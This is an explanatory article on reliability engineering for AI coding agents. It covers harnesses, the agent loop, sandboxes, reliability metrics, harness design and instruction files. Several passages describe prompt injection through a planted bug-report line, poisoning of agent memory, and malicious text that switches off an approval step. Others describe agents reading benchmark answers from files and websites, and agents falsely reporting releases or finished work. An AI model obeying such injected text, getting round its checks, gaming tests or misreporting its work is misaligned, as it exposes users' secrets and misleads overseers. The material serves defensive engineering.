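# Reliability engineering for AI coding agents: harnesses, checking, orchestration and protecting secrets in deployment

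## What a coding agent is and what surrounds it

A coding agent is a language model that works on software by opening and editing files, running commands and using the results to choose its next step. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two well-known examples. Reliability engineering for such agents aims to make them dependable enough to work on real systems. It deals mostly with the ordinary software around the model, which runs the model, checks its work and releases the result to users.

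A model by itself only takes in text and puts out text, and it keeps no memory between calls, as Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) explains. It can write a request to run a command, but another program, the harness, has to run it. The harness also calls the model in a loop, supplies its tools and context, and enforces limits on what it may do. In *My AI Adoption Journey* (2026), Hashimoto says a model and harness together must at least be able to read files, execute programs and make web requests to count as an agent.

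### One turn of the agent loop

A small shop, for example, sells its goods through a web service. The service keeps its orders in a database, which it opens with a password. It charges customers' cards through a payment company, which identifies the shop by a key. It runs on rented cloud machines, and anyone with the shop's deployment token can replace the running program. The password, key and token are all secrets, meaning strings of characters that grant access to whoever holds them. The shop's developer asks an agent to add support for discount codes at checkout and then release the feature.

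*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex handles a request like this. Other coding agents work similarly.

1. The harness builds a prompt. Along with the developer's request, the prompt contains general instructions, a list of the available tools, a note on which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask permission, and the name of the folder it is working in.
2. The harness sends the prompt to the model, which generates a reply token by token (a token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one).
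3. The reply contains either a final message or a tool call, which is a structured request for the harness to carry out. Here the first one might be to run the shell command `cat checkout.py`, which prints the shop's checkout code.
4. The harness runs the command and appends both the request and its output to the prompt.
5. The longer prompt goes back to the model. The cycle repeats until the model produces a message with no tool call in it, and control returns to the developer.

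Bolin calls everything from the request to the final message one turn, which can include hundreds of tool calls. In the shop's case, the model might next request a search for the code that calculates prices, then two edits, a test run, and another edit because a test failed. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes the same cycle as gathering context, taking action and verifying results, with phases that blend into each other.

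The model keeps no state between calls, so Codex resends the entire conversation every time. The old prompt is normally an exact prefix of the new one, which lets the provider reuse its earlier computation, though changing the model, tools or sandbox settings partway through can prevent this reuse. Tool output also stays in the conversation. If the agent opens a settings file that contains the database password, Codex sends the password to the model's provider with each later call until something removes it.

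The prompt can't grow forever because every model has a context window, the maximum number of input and output tokens combined that it can handle in one call. When a conversation passes a set threshold, Codex performs compaction, which replaces the history with a shorter substitute, and the agent continues from there.

The folder and network limits in step 1 make up a sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts which files, networks and systems a running program can reach. A sandbox may not cover every tool an agent uses, so its coverage is worth checking. The Codex sandbox applies to commands run through Codex's own shell tool. Tools from other suppliers, which connect through a common standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP), are outside it and must enforce their own limits.

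### From an edit to a release

At this point the discount feature exists on only one machine. The shop keeps its code in a repository, which holds the files and the history of every change to them. The agent adds to that history by making a commit, a recorded set of changes with a short description. It then opens a pull request, a proposal to merge its commits into the main version of the code. People or programs can review the proposal before the merge.

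The pull request starts the CI/CD (continuous integration and continuous delivery) pipeline, a series of automated steps that build, test and release the software whenever the code changes. The code-hosting company GitHub runs a widely used pipeline service, in which one workflow might test every pull request and another might deploy the merged ones to production, the live system that customers use. The steps run on machines called runners, which GitHub supplies or the shop hosts itself. In the simplest arrangement, the runner that performs the release holds the deployment token while it works, and the live service holds the database password and the payment key while it is running.

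An agent can carry out this whole process. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an OpenAI team whose agents wrote a product of about a million lines of code. From a single prompt, an agent can reproduce a bug, fix it, open a pull request, respond to reviewers, repair a failed build and merge the change, asking a person only when judgement is needed. Lopopolo warns that this depends heavily on how that repository is set up, and that other teams shouldn't expect it without a similar investment.

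While it works, an agent reads text that its owner didn't write, such as bug reports, web pages and the documentation of other people's libraries. This exposes it to prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions that an outsider has placed in text it should treat only as data. Suppose a stranger files a bug report about the shop's checkout page, and the last line tells any AI system working on the problem to paste the settings file into its reply. A human developer would find that line odd and ignore it. But the agent's prompt contains both that line and the developer's own request, and the model is not guaranteed to treat them differently.

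### Where the term "harness engineering" comes from

In *What makes a harness a harness* (2026), De Macedo traces the word "harness" from the Old French *harneis*, meaning equipment or armour, to the straps that tie a draught horse to a cart, and then to the "test harness" of software engineering, a set of scripts that runs code under controlled conditions. By January 2026, Bolin was using the word for the layer around the model in Codex.

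"Harness engineering" as the name of an activity dates from the following month. In a post of 5 February, Mitchell Hashimoto, a programmer who drew his examples from his work on the Ghostty terminal, used it for the habit of engineering a fix whenever an agent makes a mistake, so that the agent never makes that mistake again. Some fixes were new lines in AGENTS.md, a file of standing instructions that goes into the agent's prompt. Others were programs, such as scripts that take screenshots or run selected tests, that let the agent detect its own mistakes. Hashimoto offered to switch to a better name if one already existed.

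Six days later OpenAI published Lopopolo's article with the phrase in its title. The article hardly uses the word otherwise. Böckeler, in *Harness Engineering* (2026), an engineer at the consultancy Thoughtworks, counted a single mention in the text and wondered whether the title was an afterthought inspired by Hashimoto. (The single mention is of "evaluation harnesses", which are a different thing.)

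The formula most people now quote, "Agent = Model + Harness", came slightly later. Vivek Trivedy of LangChain, a company that makes software for building agents, first wrote about the subject on 17 February in *Improving Deep Agents with harness engineering* (2026). Trivedy set out the formula on 10 March in *The Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), adding "If you're not the model, you're the harness." Writers disagree about who coined the term. Osmani's *Agent Harness Engineering* credits Trivedy. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a source-code study of eleven coding harnesses by Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, traces the first use to Hashimoto, and the dates of the posts support this.

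The meaning became much broader in the process. Hashimoto meant something an agent's user does, one mistake at a time, while Trivedy's formula covers all code and configuration outside the model. Böckeler's longer article of April, *Harness engineering for coding agent users* (2026), reconciles the two by splitting the harness into layers. The agent's maker builds the inner layer, which includes the system prompt and the method for finding relevant code. Users build an outer layer for their own project from instructions, tests and other checks. Our shop's developer will probably never touch the inner layer, but can add a test that no discount pushes a price below zero and have the agent run it after every edit.

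The word has since spread further, reaching policy work in July with United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026). A newer term, from Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, already covers some of the same ideas.

### Frameworks, evaluation harnesses and orchestrators

Several related terms are easily confused, and Hugging Face acknowledges that many of them have no universally accepted definition. The agent framework is the easiest to distinguish from a harness. A framework, such as LangGraph or AutoGen, is a library that a developer imports to build an agent, whereas a harness is a running program that the developer works inside. Barbaste and colleagues say that even this distinction is fading, because harness makers now publish their harnesses as libraries and framework makers have started to ship harnesses.

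An agent harness wraps a model so that it can act, while an evaluation harness gives the complete agent a set of test tasks and scores the results. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that an agent's score measures the agent harness and the model working together, which people often forget when they read league tables of models.

The sources disagree about what "orchestrator" means. Hugging Face and Barbaste et al. use it for a controller that coordinates several agents, each with its own harness. De Macedo uses it for a program that runs a fixed sequence of steps regardless of their results. That narrower sense would exclude a lead agent that changes its plan when another agent reports a problem, which is a good reason to prefer the broader one.

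De Macedo also proposes a test for whether something is an agent harness. It must run a loop in which each step depends on the result of the last, give the model tools that can change something outside it, select what goes into the context according to the task, and include at least one control that works whatever the model does. A cap on the number of tool calls satisfies the last condition, but an instruction in the prompt or a log that only records what happened does not. The third condition seems too strict to match common usage. Barbaste and colleagues include mini-SWE-agent, a research program of about 100 lines, among their eleven harnesses, even though it keeps its whole history. The fourth condition seems the most useful, since it separates the limits a harness enforces from instructions the model may not follow.

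### Why ordinary reliability methods need adapting

Much of what engineers have learned about making software dependable still applies to coding agents. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) reviews the standard methods, from listing in advance how each part could fail to tracking whether failures become rarer as repairs accumulate. It concludes that the methods carry over but that some of their terms need reinterpreting. For example, a "repair" may now be a tighter permission, and "time in use" may be a count of tool calls.

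The deeper difficulty is that the model at the centre of a coding agent can respond differently to the same input. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) sets out the simplest textbook picture, in which an engineer fixes a program's configuration and starting state, and the same input then always produces the same response. The only uncertainty is which inputs will turn up. A coding agent asked twice for the discount feature, however, may write two different programs, only one of which works. Anthropic's guide gives the example of an agent that succeeds on 90% of its attempts at one task and 50% at another, so it may fail a task that it passed in the previous round of testing. In *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* (2026), Mullen and Gunderman, two engineers writing for Google, therefore advise developers to watch pass rates over large batches rather than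 block a change to an agent because of one bad test run.

Rewording a request without changing the task can alter the behaviour too. And evidence goes stale: Pan and colleagues hold that a tested system needs retesting in the affected parts whenever its model, prompt, tools or policies change. (The discount code itself, once written, is an ordinary program, and ordinary tests work on it perfectly well. It's the process that wrote it that varies.)

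An agent can also be wrong about its own work. Anthropic gives the example of a flight-booking agent that says "Your flight has been booked", which is true only if the airline's database contains a reservation. When Trivedy examined failed runs of LangChain's coding agent, the most common pattern was that it wrote a solution, reread the code, decided it was fine and stopped without running anything.

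*When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) describes a worse kind of failure, drawn from eight weeks of incidents in one agent system in continuous use. In four of them, stray error logs, old alerts or similar text entered the model's context, and the model turned it into confident but false statements to the user, including reports of software releases that didn't exist and made-up repair instructions for the operating system of the machine it ran on. The paper calls this "fail-plausible". Four incidents in a single system are too few to show how common the problem is, but the mechanism follows directly from the loop, because an error message in the prompt is more text for the model to continue from. Conventional monitoring is poorly suited to this failure because a crashed program goes quiet or raises an alarm, while the agent sends a readable report.

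Prompt injection also breaks a common assumption in reliability estimates, that future inputs will be random draws from the same mix as past ones, because an attacker chooses what to send. If one phrasing in ten thousand gets the shop's agent to reveal the payment key, the attacker needs to find it only once and can then send it every time. The text can also arrive before the day of the attack. Pan and colleagues point to experiments in which outsiders planted material in an agent's memory or reference documents, where it could steer the agent's actions later. They advise specifying an agent's work as carefully as a junior operator's, while "restricting its authority as if it were an untrusted service account". For the shop, that would mean letting the agent write the discount feature and propose its release, but keeping the deployment token where the agent can't read it.

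## How reliability is defined and measured

Engineers usually define reliability as the probability that a system does its intended job without failure, for a stated period and under stated conditions. Pan and colleagues argue that a reliability claim about an AI system needs a definition of failure, a description of its operating conditions, and evidence for the exact configuration that the developer deploys.

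For the shop's agent, failures would include writing a discount code feature that results in the wrong price. Pan and colleagues would also count a good result reached in an unacceptable way, such as writing a correct feature but reading the payment key in the process. Asking a person for help counts as a success if the agent lacks the information to continue. Their strictest rule is that a correct answer reached by unsound reasoning is still a failure. This rule is hard to apply because, as they acknowledge, a model's written reasoning may be a justification produced after the fact.

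The conditions would cover which repository the agent works on, what kinds of request it accepts, which tools it has, and whether strangers can supply text that it reads. Testing under those conditions takes more runs than people tend to expect. If the shop tried its agent on 300 independent, representative tasks and saw no failures, it could conclude with 95% confidence only that the true failure rate is below about 1%.

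Once the agent is in use, the shop has to record both how often it fails and how much work it does, which could be counted in tasks or hours, to calculate a failure rate. Pan and colleagues illustrate this with 479 occasions on which self-driving test cars from four companies dropped out of autonomous mode. Ranking the companies by number of events gives a different order from ranking them by events per mile. The apparent slight decline in Waymo's rate could not be distinguished from chance once the analysis allowed for more variation in the events than a simple random process would predict.

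Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, doubt that agents fit the classical definition yet. Developers don't agree on what counts as a failure, an agent may meet web pages and tools that nobody listed in advance, and its environment keeps changing. They therefore measure several kinds of behaviour instead of a single probability. Their doubt applies most to general comparisons between models. A team with one repository and a short list of permitted tasks can probably describe its failures and conditions well enough to start counting failures.

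### How errors compound over a long task

Suppose an agent takes 100 steps to build a feature, each step has a 99% chance of going right, and a single wrong step ruins the result. If errors are independent and nothing repairs them, the chance that every step succeeds is 0.99^100, or about 37%. If each step has a 99.9% chance of going right, it is about 90%.

Both assumptions matter a great deal. With 99% reliability per step, up to 99% of runs could be flawless if all the errors fall in the same few runs, perhaps because the agent misread the request at the start, but none will be if every run contains exactly one error. Because the per-step figure is compatible with either result and anything in between, a developer has to measure whole tasks. Pan and colleagues give a similar warning about multiplying the reliabilities of several agents, which may fail together. With repair, 99% per step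 would effectively become 99.9% if a test exposed nine errors in ten and the agent fixed those nine.

A similar calculation works with time in place of steps. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of task an agent can complete with 50% or 80% probability, where length means the time a skilled person would need. If an agent were equally likely to go wrong in every minute of work, its 80% length would be about a third of its 50% length. An agent that finished ten-hour tasks half the time would then reach 99% only on tasks of about nine minutes. Real agents may not follow this curve, but it shows how much the reported length can depend on the success rate chosen.

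### pass@k and pass^k

When an agent attempts the same task k times, pass@k is the chance that at least one attempt succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all of them do. The table compares three hypothetical agents with the same average success rate, assuming that attempts are independent.

| Success rate by task | Average | pass@8 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on every task | 90% | almost 100% | 43% |
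| 100% on half the tasks, 80% on the other half | 90% | almost 100% | 58% |
| 100% on nine tasks in ten, 0% on the tenth | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The average doesn't show how failures are distributed across tasks. For any given average, pass^k is lowest when the success rate is the same on every task, because then any task can fail. The agent that always fails the same tenth of its tasks has the worst pass@8 in the table, but it may be the easiest to work with, because its developer can find out which tasks those are and give them to someone else.

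pass@k suits a developer who can afford several attempts and has a dependable way to recognise a good one. If every attempt goes straight to customers, pass^k is the more relevant number. The shop's agent might handle fifty routine requests a month, and the owner will care whether all fifty work.

### Twelve measures from the Princeton study

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University presented the most detailed attempt so far to measure these properties at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. They looked at how industries such as aviation, nuclear power and car-making judge reliability, and found four recurring concerns. Consistency means behaving the same way under the same conditions, and robustness means coping when conditions change. Predictability means knowing when failure is likely. Safety, which they use in a narrow sense, means limiting the damage when failure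 happens. They divide these concerns into twelve measures, each scored from 0 to 1, where 1 is best.

| Dimension | Measure | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the share of a task's runs that succeed |
| | Mix of actions | 1 minus the average difference between runs in how often each type of action occurs (Jensen–Shannon divergence) |
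| | Order of actions | 1 minus the share of edits it takes to turn one run's sequence of actions into another's |
| | Resources | A score that falls as cost, time and number of calls vary more between runs |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy with failing tools divided by normal accuracy, with a maximum of 1 |
| | Environment | The same ratio, with renamed fields and different data formats |
| | Wording | The same ratio, with reworded instructions |
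| Predictability | Calibration | 1 minus the average gap between stated confidence and actual success rate |
| | Discrimination | Chance that a randomly chosen success had higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen failure |
| | Brier score | 1 minus the average squared gap between confidence and result (1 for success, 0 for failure) |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks in which the agent breaks no rule |
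| | Harm | 1 minus the average severity of the worst violation, counting only tasks that have one |

To illustrate outcome consistency, the paper gives the example of an airline's agent that receives the same refund request five times, approves it three times and refuses it twice. If approval is correct, the success rate p is 0.6 and the score is (1.2 − 1)², or 0.04. Four successes out of five would score 0.36. Five successes and no successes would both score 1, because an agent that always fails is as consistent as one that always succeeds.

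An earlier version of the paper got this formula wrong. When a task had both passes and failures, the estimated spread between runs was always larger than the maximum it was compared with. The score therefore came out negative and was rounded up to zero, so four successes out of five scored the same as three. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's public dashboard, explains the correction. The corrected score is still slightly too high when there are few runs. An agent that succeeds at random half the time on a task would score 0.2 on average over five runs, although its ideal score is 0.

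An agent can be well calibrated without discriminating between its correct and incorrect work. If it reports 80% confidence in everything and is right 80% of the time, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence does not help decide which changes a person should look at because it is the same for all of them. Its discrimination is 0.5, the level of chance. The study uses the Brier score, which reflects both properties, as its overall score for predictability.

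The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, predictability and robustness. Rabanser and colleagues exclude safety because an average could hide rare but serious harm, such as when an agent behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1%.

### How the team ran the tests

The study covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. It uses 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require an agent to search the web, read files and combine several pieces of information. It also uses 26 tasks from τ-bench, in which the agent handles simulated airline customers and succeeds only if the bookings database ends up in the right state. The τ-bench airline set originally had 50 tasks, but other researchers had found errors in 24 of them.

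The protocol called for five runs of each task. The team set the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output, to zero for models that allowed it. Another model, GPT-4o, wrote five versions of each instruction in the style of a hurried user, with typos and abbreviations. After each task, the agent rated its own confidence from 0 to 100, and GPT-4o checked the record of the run for broken rules.

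To test robustness to faults, the team's software gave each call a 20% chance of triggering a fault, such as a timeout or a server error. According to the pseudocode in the paper, the software itself then retried the failed call up to three times, with a 30% chance of recovery on the first retry, 50% on the second and 70% on the third. All three retries fail about one time in ten, so only about 2% of calls reached the agent as faults, which makes the test milder than the 20% rate suggests.

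### What the results show

The main finding is that two years of new models brought large gains in accuracy but only small gains in overall reliability. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Averaged over both benchmarks, accuracy ranges from 17% to 80% across models, while overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. Part of this contrast comes from the reliability scale, because a model that fails nearly every task is consistent and so starts with a fairly high score, which leaves less room to improve.

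The individual measures are more informative. The table shows four of the 15 models. The GAIA figures come from Princeton's *Benchmark* page. The τ-bench figures come from Princeton's *Provider* page for Google and its pages on *Claude 3 Haiku*, *GPT-5.2* and *GPT-5.5*.

| Benchmark | Model | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Calibration | Discrimination | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
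| GAIA | Claude 3 Haiku | 12.9% | 0.84 | 0.38 | 0.73 | 0.99 |
| GAIA | GPT-5.2 | 33.2% | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| GAIA | GPT-5.5 | 62.8% | 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.99 |
| GAIA | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 79.2% | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 1.00 |
| τ-bench | Claude 3 Haiku | 20.5% | 0.76 | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.36 |
| τ-bench | GPT-5.2 | 60.3% | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.95 |
| τ-bench | GPT-5.5 | 79.5% | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.94 |
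| τ-bench | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 80.8% | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.52 | 0.97 |

The τ-bench figures seem to be based on three runs per task, not five. GPT-5.5's accuracy of 79.5% matches 62 successes in 78 runs (26 tasks, three runs each), and no whole number of successes in 130 runs (five each) would give that figure. With so few runs, small differences mean little. GPT-5.2 had mixed results on six tasks and GPT-5.5 on five, and that difference of one task accounts for the whole difference in their outcome consistency.

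The lack of progress in consistency is clearer on GAIA, which is the larger sample. GPT-5.5 got nearly twice as many answers right as GPT-5.2, but its outcome consistency hardly changed. Its score of 0.60 means that, with five runs per task, two runs of the same task ended differently about a quarter of the time. Claude 3 Haiku, the oldest model in the study, has the same outcome consistency as Gemini 3.5 Flash, the newest, because Haiku fails most tasks every time. Smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they have more ways to approach a problem.

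Agents also tended to choose a similar mix of actions each time but perform them in a different order, which the paper treats as a weakness in planning. That may be too harsh, because an agent can often read two files in either order without affecting the result, and a measure that considers order is harder to score well on than one that ignores it.

Calibration has improved considerably. Early models were badly overconfident, and newer ones, Anthropic's in particular, give confidence estimates much closer to their actual success rates. Discrimination has generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the latest models do worse than older ones. Gemini 3.5 Flash is right about 80% of the time on both benchmarks, yet its confidence is only slightly better than chance at separating its successes from its failures. If the shop had a person review only the changes to which such an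 agent gave low confidence, the reviewer would miss many of the bad ones.

Most models score close to 1 for robustness to faults, but this is weak evidence because the fault rate was low, and GPT-5.2 kept only 62% of its normal accuracy on GAIA when tools failed. Models differed more in how well they handled reworded instructions. On GAIA, one model kept 66% of its accuracy and another kept all of it. Most of the newer models handled rewording well on τ-bench, perhaps because an airline agent has only a few valid actions, while an agent that misreads a GAIA question can end up on a different search.

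Rule compliance improved the most. Claude 3 Haiku broke no rules in only 36% of its τ-bench runs, compared with 94% or more for the three newer models in the table. The most common violation across all models was charging or refunding the wrong amount. Rabanser and colleagues describe most violations as low to moderate in severity, but GPT-5.5's harm score on τ-bench is 0.40, which implies an average severity of 0.6 on a scale where "medium" is 0.5 and "high" is 1. That figure comes from only about five runs, so it could easily change with more testing.

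### Will better models make these measures redundant?

Two models with equal accuracy can behave very differently. One may fail on a fixed set of tasks that its developers can identify and guard against, while the other fails on a different set each time. A model that always succeeded would be perfectly consistent, and it could be perfectly calibrated by always reporting full confidence, which suggests that developers should work on capability and let reliability follow. Rabanser and colleagues accept this argument for a perfect model but call it "practically vacuous" for current ones, which still fail many realistic tasks. They expect this to continue because researchers keep designing harder benchmarks as models improve.

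Under the formula for outcome consistency, an agent with 80% accuracy can score anywhere from 0.36 to 1, but one with 99% accuracy can't score below 0.96. A separate consistency score would therefore add little for a narrow, fixed job that an agent almost never fails. Measures of rule-breaking and harm would still be useful, because an agent can complete every task and expose a customer's data while doing so.

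Another objection is that some of these qualities aren't always desirable. For instance, a brainstorming tool should give different answers each time. Rabanser and colleagues reply that developers can drop or reweight a measure that doesn't suit their purpose. For coding agents, they think consistency matters most inside a CI/CD pipeline, where people expect the same input to produce the same output. Differences in the code from two runs matter less, as long as both versions work.

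How reliable an agent must be depends on who reviews its work before it takes effect. The paper notes that an agent with a 90% success rate and unpredictable failures may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when it works unsupervised. Coding assistants became popular despite such failures because a person usually reviews their output. The shop loses that protection if it lets its agent merge and release changes without review.

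### How far the results apply to coding agents

Neither benchmark asks an agent to change a real software project, and each model ran in only one harness per benchmark. Rabanser and colleagues plan to test the Claude Code and Codex harnesses, which could give quite different results. The newest models in the study, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, date from April and May 2026, so the scores don't describe the models developers were using by the end of that year.

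Setting the temperature to zero may also make agents look more consistent than they would be at the settings that give the best accuracy. The safety scores depend on GPT-4o's judgement, which can be wrong. The study leaves out deliberate attacks and doesn't measure how quickly people can detect, stop and reverse a failure. Pan and colleagues call this recoverability and add it to the four dimensions, along with governability, which is how well people can audit and constrain a system's decisions over time.

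A test can easily measure the wrong thing. Before publishing the final version, the team found that agents could get GAIA's answers in three ways: the answer was in a file the agent could open, some folder names revealed which benchmark it was taking, and some agents visited websites that hosted the answers. The test harness also lacked a component for reading Excel files, so every task with an Excel file failed, whatever the model. The team fixed all of these problems. A developer who builds a private test set from past bugs faces the same risk if the agent can find the fixes in the repository's history.

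## The parts of a harness and how much they matter

Commercial harnesses have become very large. Barbaste and colleagues counted about 1.1 million lines in Codex's source code in July 2026, nearly twice as many as three months earlier. By contrast, the core of mini-SWE-agent fits in about 100 lines. The developers of both have to decide how the harness will handle each of the same seven jobs, or whether to leave that job out.

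The table shows the simplest and fullest versions of each part among the eleven harnesses in the study. The last column gives a failure that at least one of these harnesses has code to prevent.

| Part | Job | Simplest form | Fullest form | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loop | Alternates model calls with tool calls and decides when to stop | A plain `while` loop (mini-SWE-agent) | A replayable log of every event, with some tools running in parallel (OpenHands) | The agent keeps repeating a call that fails |
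| Model integration | Assembles the prompt and talks to the model's provider | One library call and one prompt template (mini-SWE-agent) | Five purpose-built connections and 29 provider plug-ins (Hermes) | A reply hits the length limit partway through a tool call |
| Tools | Let the agent read, edit and run things | A shell only (mini-SWE-agent) | 43 tools, many of which load only when needed (Claude Code) | An edit fails because the text to replace doesn't match the file |
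| Memory and context | Decide what the model sees now and keeps for later | The whole history (mini-SWE-agent) | A background agent that collects lessons from past sessions (Codex) | A summary loses an early decision |
| Safety | Decides what may run and what needs permission | Limits on steps and cost (mini-SWE-agent) | Written rules, a model that reviews risky commands, and a sandbox (Codex) | Malicious text gets the agent to switch off its own approval step |
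| Orchestration | Starts and coordinates helper agents | None (Aider) | Agents that start agents of their own (Claude Code) | A helper gets tools that its parent doesn't have |
| Extensibility | Lets users add abilities | Replaceable Python components (mini-SWE-agent) | Plug-ins from a marketplace (Codex) | Descriptions of added tools fill the context window |

File editing shows how much work can go into a single tool. Claude Code's edit tool takes existing text and its replacement, and it requires the existing text to appear exactly once in the file. If the shop's agent tries to change `total = price * quantity` but quotes it without the spaces around the asterisk, the tool returns an error and the agent has to try again. OpenCode tries nine increasingly tolerant ways to find the text, and Gemini CLI can use a model to repair the request. Barbaste and colleagues recommend exact matching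 for the strongest models and tolerant matching for weaker ones.

A reply that ends too early can be more dangerous. If the model is writing a command to delete `orders/archive/2019` and the reply stops after `orders`, the command is still valid but would delete everything in `orders`. Pi, a deliberately small harness, does not run any tool call from a reply that hit the length limit.

Harnesses differ in how they handle an agent that is stuck in a loop. Gemini CLI stops the agent after five identical tool calls, and OpenCode pauses after three to ask the user what to do. Claude Code and Codex had no automatic loop detection in the versions that Barbaste and colleagues examined.

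Much of the extra code in large harnesses has little to do with completing tasks. About three-fifths of OpenCode's code, excluding tests, is for its terminal, web and desktop interfaces and for connections to other programs.

### A minimal harness

The pseudocode below is a working outline of a harness. Its limits of 50 steps and $5 come from a 90-line example by Barbaste and colleagues.

```
messages = [instructions, task]
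steps = 0
cost = 0

while steps < 50 and cost < 5.00:
    reply = call_model(messages, tools)
    steps = steps + 1
    cost = cost + reply.cost
    add reply to messages

    if reply contains no tool calls:
        return reply.text

    for each call in reply.tool_calls:
        result = run(call, time_limit = 120 seconds)
        if the call failed:
            result = the error message
        add shorten(result) to messages

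return "Stopped: step or cost limit reached"
```

The program checks both limits before each call, but the agent can still spend slightly more than $5 because the harness gets the price of a call only after making it. If a command fails, the run continues and the error message goes back to the model, which can try something else.

This harness lacks compaction and a sandbox, and it accepts the model's final message without checking whether the work is finished.

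### Guides and sensors

Böckeler's *Harness engineering for coding agent users* divides the controls that users add in the outer layer into guides, which steer the agent before it acts, and sensors, which check the result and give feedback. For the shop, a line in AGENTS.md saying that the code stores prices in whole cents is a guide, and the test that no discount pushes a price below zero is a sensor.

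Without sensors, an agent gets no feedback on whether it followed its guides correctly. If it has sensors but no guides, it may make and correct the same mistake in every session. When a problem keeps recurring, Böckeler advises improving both the guides and the sensors.

Either kind of control can be an ordinary program or depend on a model's judgement. Ordinary programs, such as tests and type checkers, usually take seconds or less and give dependable results, so an agent can run them after every change. A model that reviews code is slower and less consistent, but it can detect problems that are hard to define in advance, such as two functions that do the same job in different ways.

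Böckeler compared these controls with a list of common agent mistakes. Programs reliably caught duplicated code, missing test coverage and code that broke the intended structure. Neither programs nor models reliably caught misdiagnosed bugs, unnecessary features or misunderstood instructions. If the shop's developer never said whether customers can combine two discount codes, no sensor can determine the right answer.

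Old, disorganised software needs these controls most, but it often lacks the clear internal boundaries that would make them easy to write.

### A rule in a prompt and a rule in a linter

Suppose the shop's developer wants the code for web pages to get orders through a single service and never read the database directly. The developer could put that rule in AGENTS.md. The model will probably follow it, but nothing happens if it doesn't.

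The other option is a linter, a program that inspects source code without running it. When a page imports the database code, the linter fails with a message such as:

```
checkout_page.py imports orders_db.
Pages must not read the database directly.
Use get_order() from order_service.py instead.
```

The harness adds this message to the prompt, so the model receives the repair instructions right after making the mistake. Böckeler calls this "a positive kind of prompt injection". The rule takes up no space in the context window until the agent breaks it, and it works as well six hours into a session as it does at the start.

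A rule written in a prompt can also give a false sense of security. The description of OpenCode's edit tool warns that an edit will fail if the agent hasn't read the file first, but Barbaste and colleagues looked for code that enforces this and found none. Hermes does enforce a rule with a similar purpose. If the agent has changed code but has no fresh evidence that the change works, the harness rejects its final answer and makes it continue.

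Linters work well for rules about the form and structure of code, but a rule about what the program does, such as never charging a negative price, usually needs a test. Someone also has to make sure that the linter runs and that the agent can't edit the linter's settings.

### OpenAI's million-line experiment

Lopopolo describes the most ambitious published use of these ideas, a project at OpenAI. The team started with an empty repository in late August 2025 and decided that people would write none of the code. Five months later the repository held about a million lines, including tests, documentation and internal tools. Three engineers, later seven, had used Codex to produce roughly 1,500 merged pull requests, and hundreds of people inside OpenAI had used the product.

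Progress was slow at first, which Lopopolo attributes to missing tools and structure around the agent. When the agent failed, the engineers asked what it lacked and had Codex build it. They made it possible to start a separate copy of the application for every change and gave the agent control of a browser and access to logs and performance measurements. The agent could then check for itself whether it had met an instruction such as "make the service start in under 800 milliseconds". Some runs on a single task lasted more than six hours.

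The team first put all its guidance into one large AGENTS.md file. The file took up space that the task and code needed, and the agent couldn't identify the most important rules or the outdated ones. The engineers replaced it with a file of about 100 lines that points to a folder of design documents, product specifications, plans and quality grades, which the agent opens as needed. Linters check that these documents are current and correctly linked, and an agent runs regularly to find descriptions that no longer match the code.

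Each business area of the code has six layers, from data types to the user interface, and dependencies between layers can run in only one direction. Shared services such as login and logging enter through a single interface. Linters written by Codex enforce these boundaries, along with rules on naming, file size and logging. Their error messages explain how to fix the violation. Within the boundaries, the agent can choose its own solution.

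Even so, Codex copied poor patterns that were already in the repository. For a time the engineers spent every Friday cleaning up these patterns. They then wrote "golden principles", such as using shared helper code instead of writing new versions of it, and scheduled background agents to find violations and propose fixes. A person could review most of these fixes in under a minute.

Lopopolo estimates that the project took about a tenth of the time that writing the code by hand would have taken. No second team built the same product by hand, or with Codex and an ordinary repository, for comparison, and the article gives no defect rates. The experiment shows that a small team can build and run a large product this way, but not how much time it saves. The engineers also introduced many practices together, so nobody can tell how much the map, the layers or the clean-up contributed. Lopopolo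 acknowledges that the team doesn't know how well the structure will hold up over several years.

### Do instruction files help?

AGENTS.md files are much easier to test in isolation. They range from long manuals to very short notes, such as a 21-line file in a bioinformatics library that covers only commands, code style and folder layout (*Agent READMEs*, 2025).

In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested four combinations of model and harness on two sets of Python tasks. The first set was 300 tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real bug reports in popular open-source projects. For these tasks, the agents received instruction files written by a model. The second set was 138 new tasks from 12 less familiar repositories whose developers had already written such files. On this set, they compared the developers' file, a model-written file and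 no file.

Compared with having no file, model-written files lowered the success rate by 0.5 points on the first set and 2 points on the second, while developers' files raised it by 2.4 points. None of these differences was statistically significant, but developers' files did significantly better than model-written ones. The effect on cost was clearer. Model-written files made each task 20% to 23% more expensive on average, and developers' files added up to 19%.

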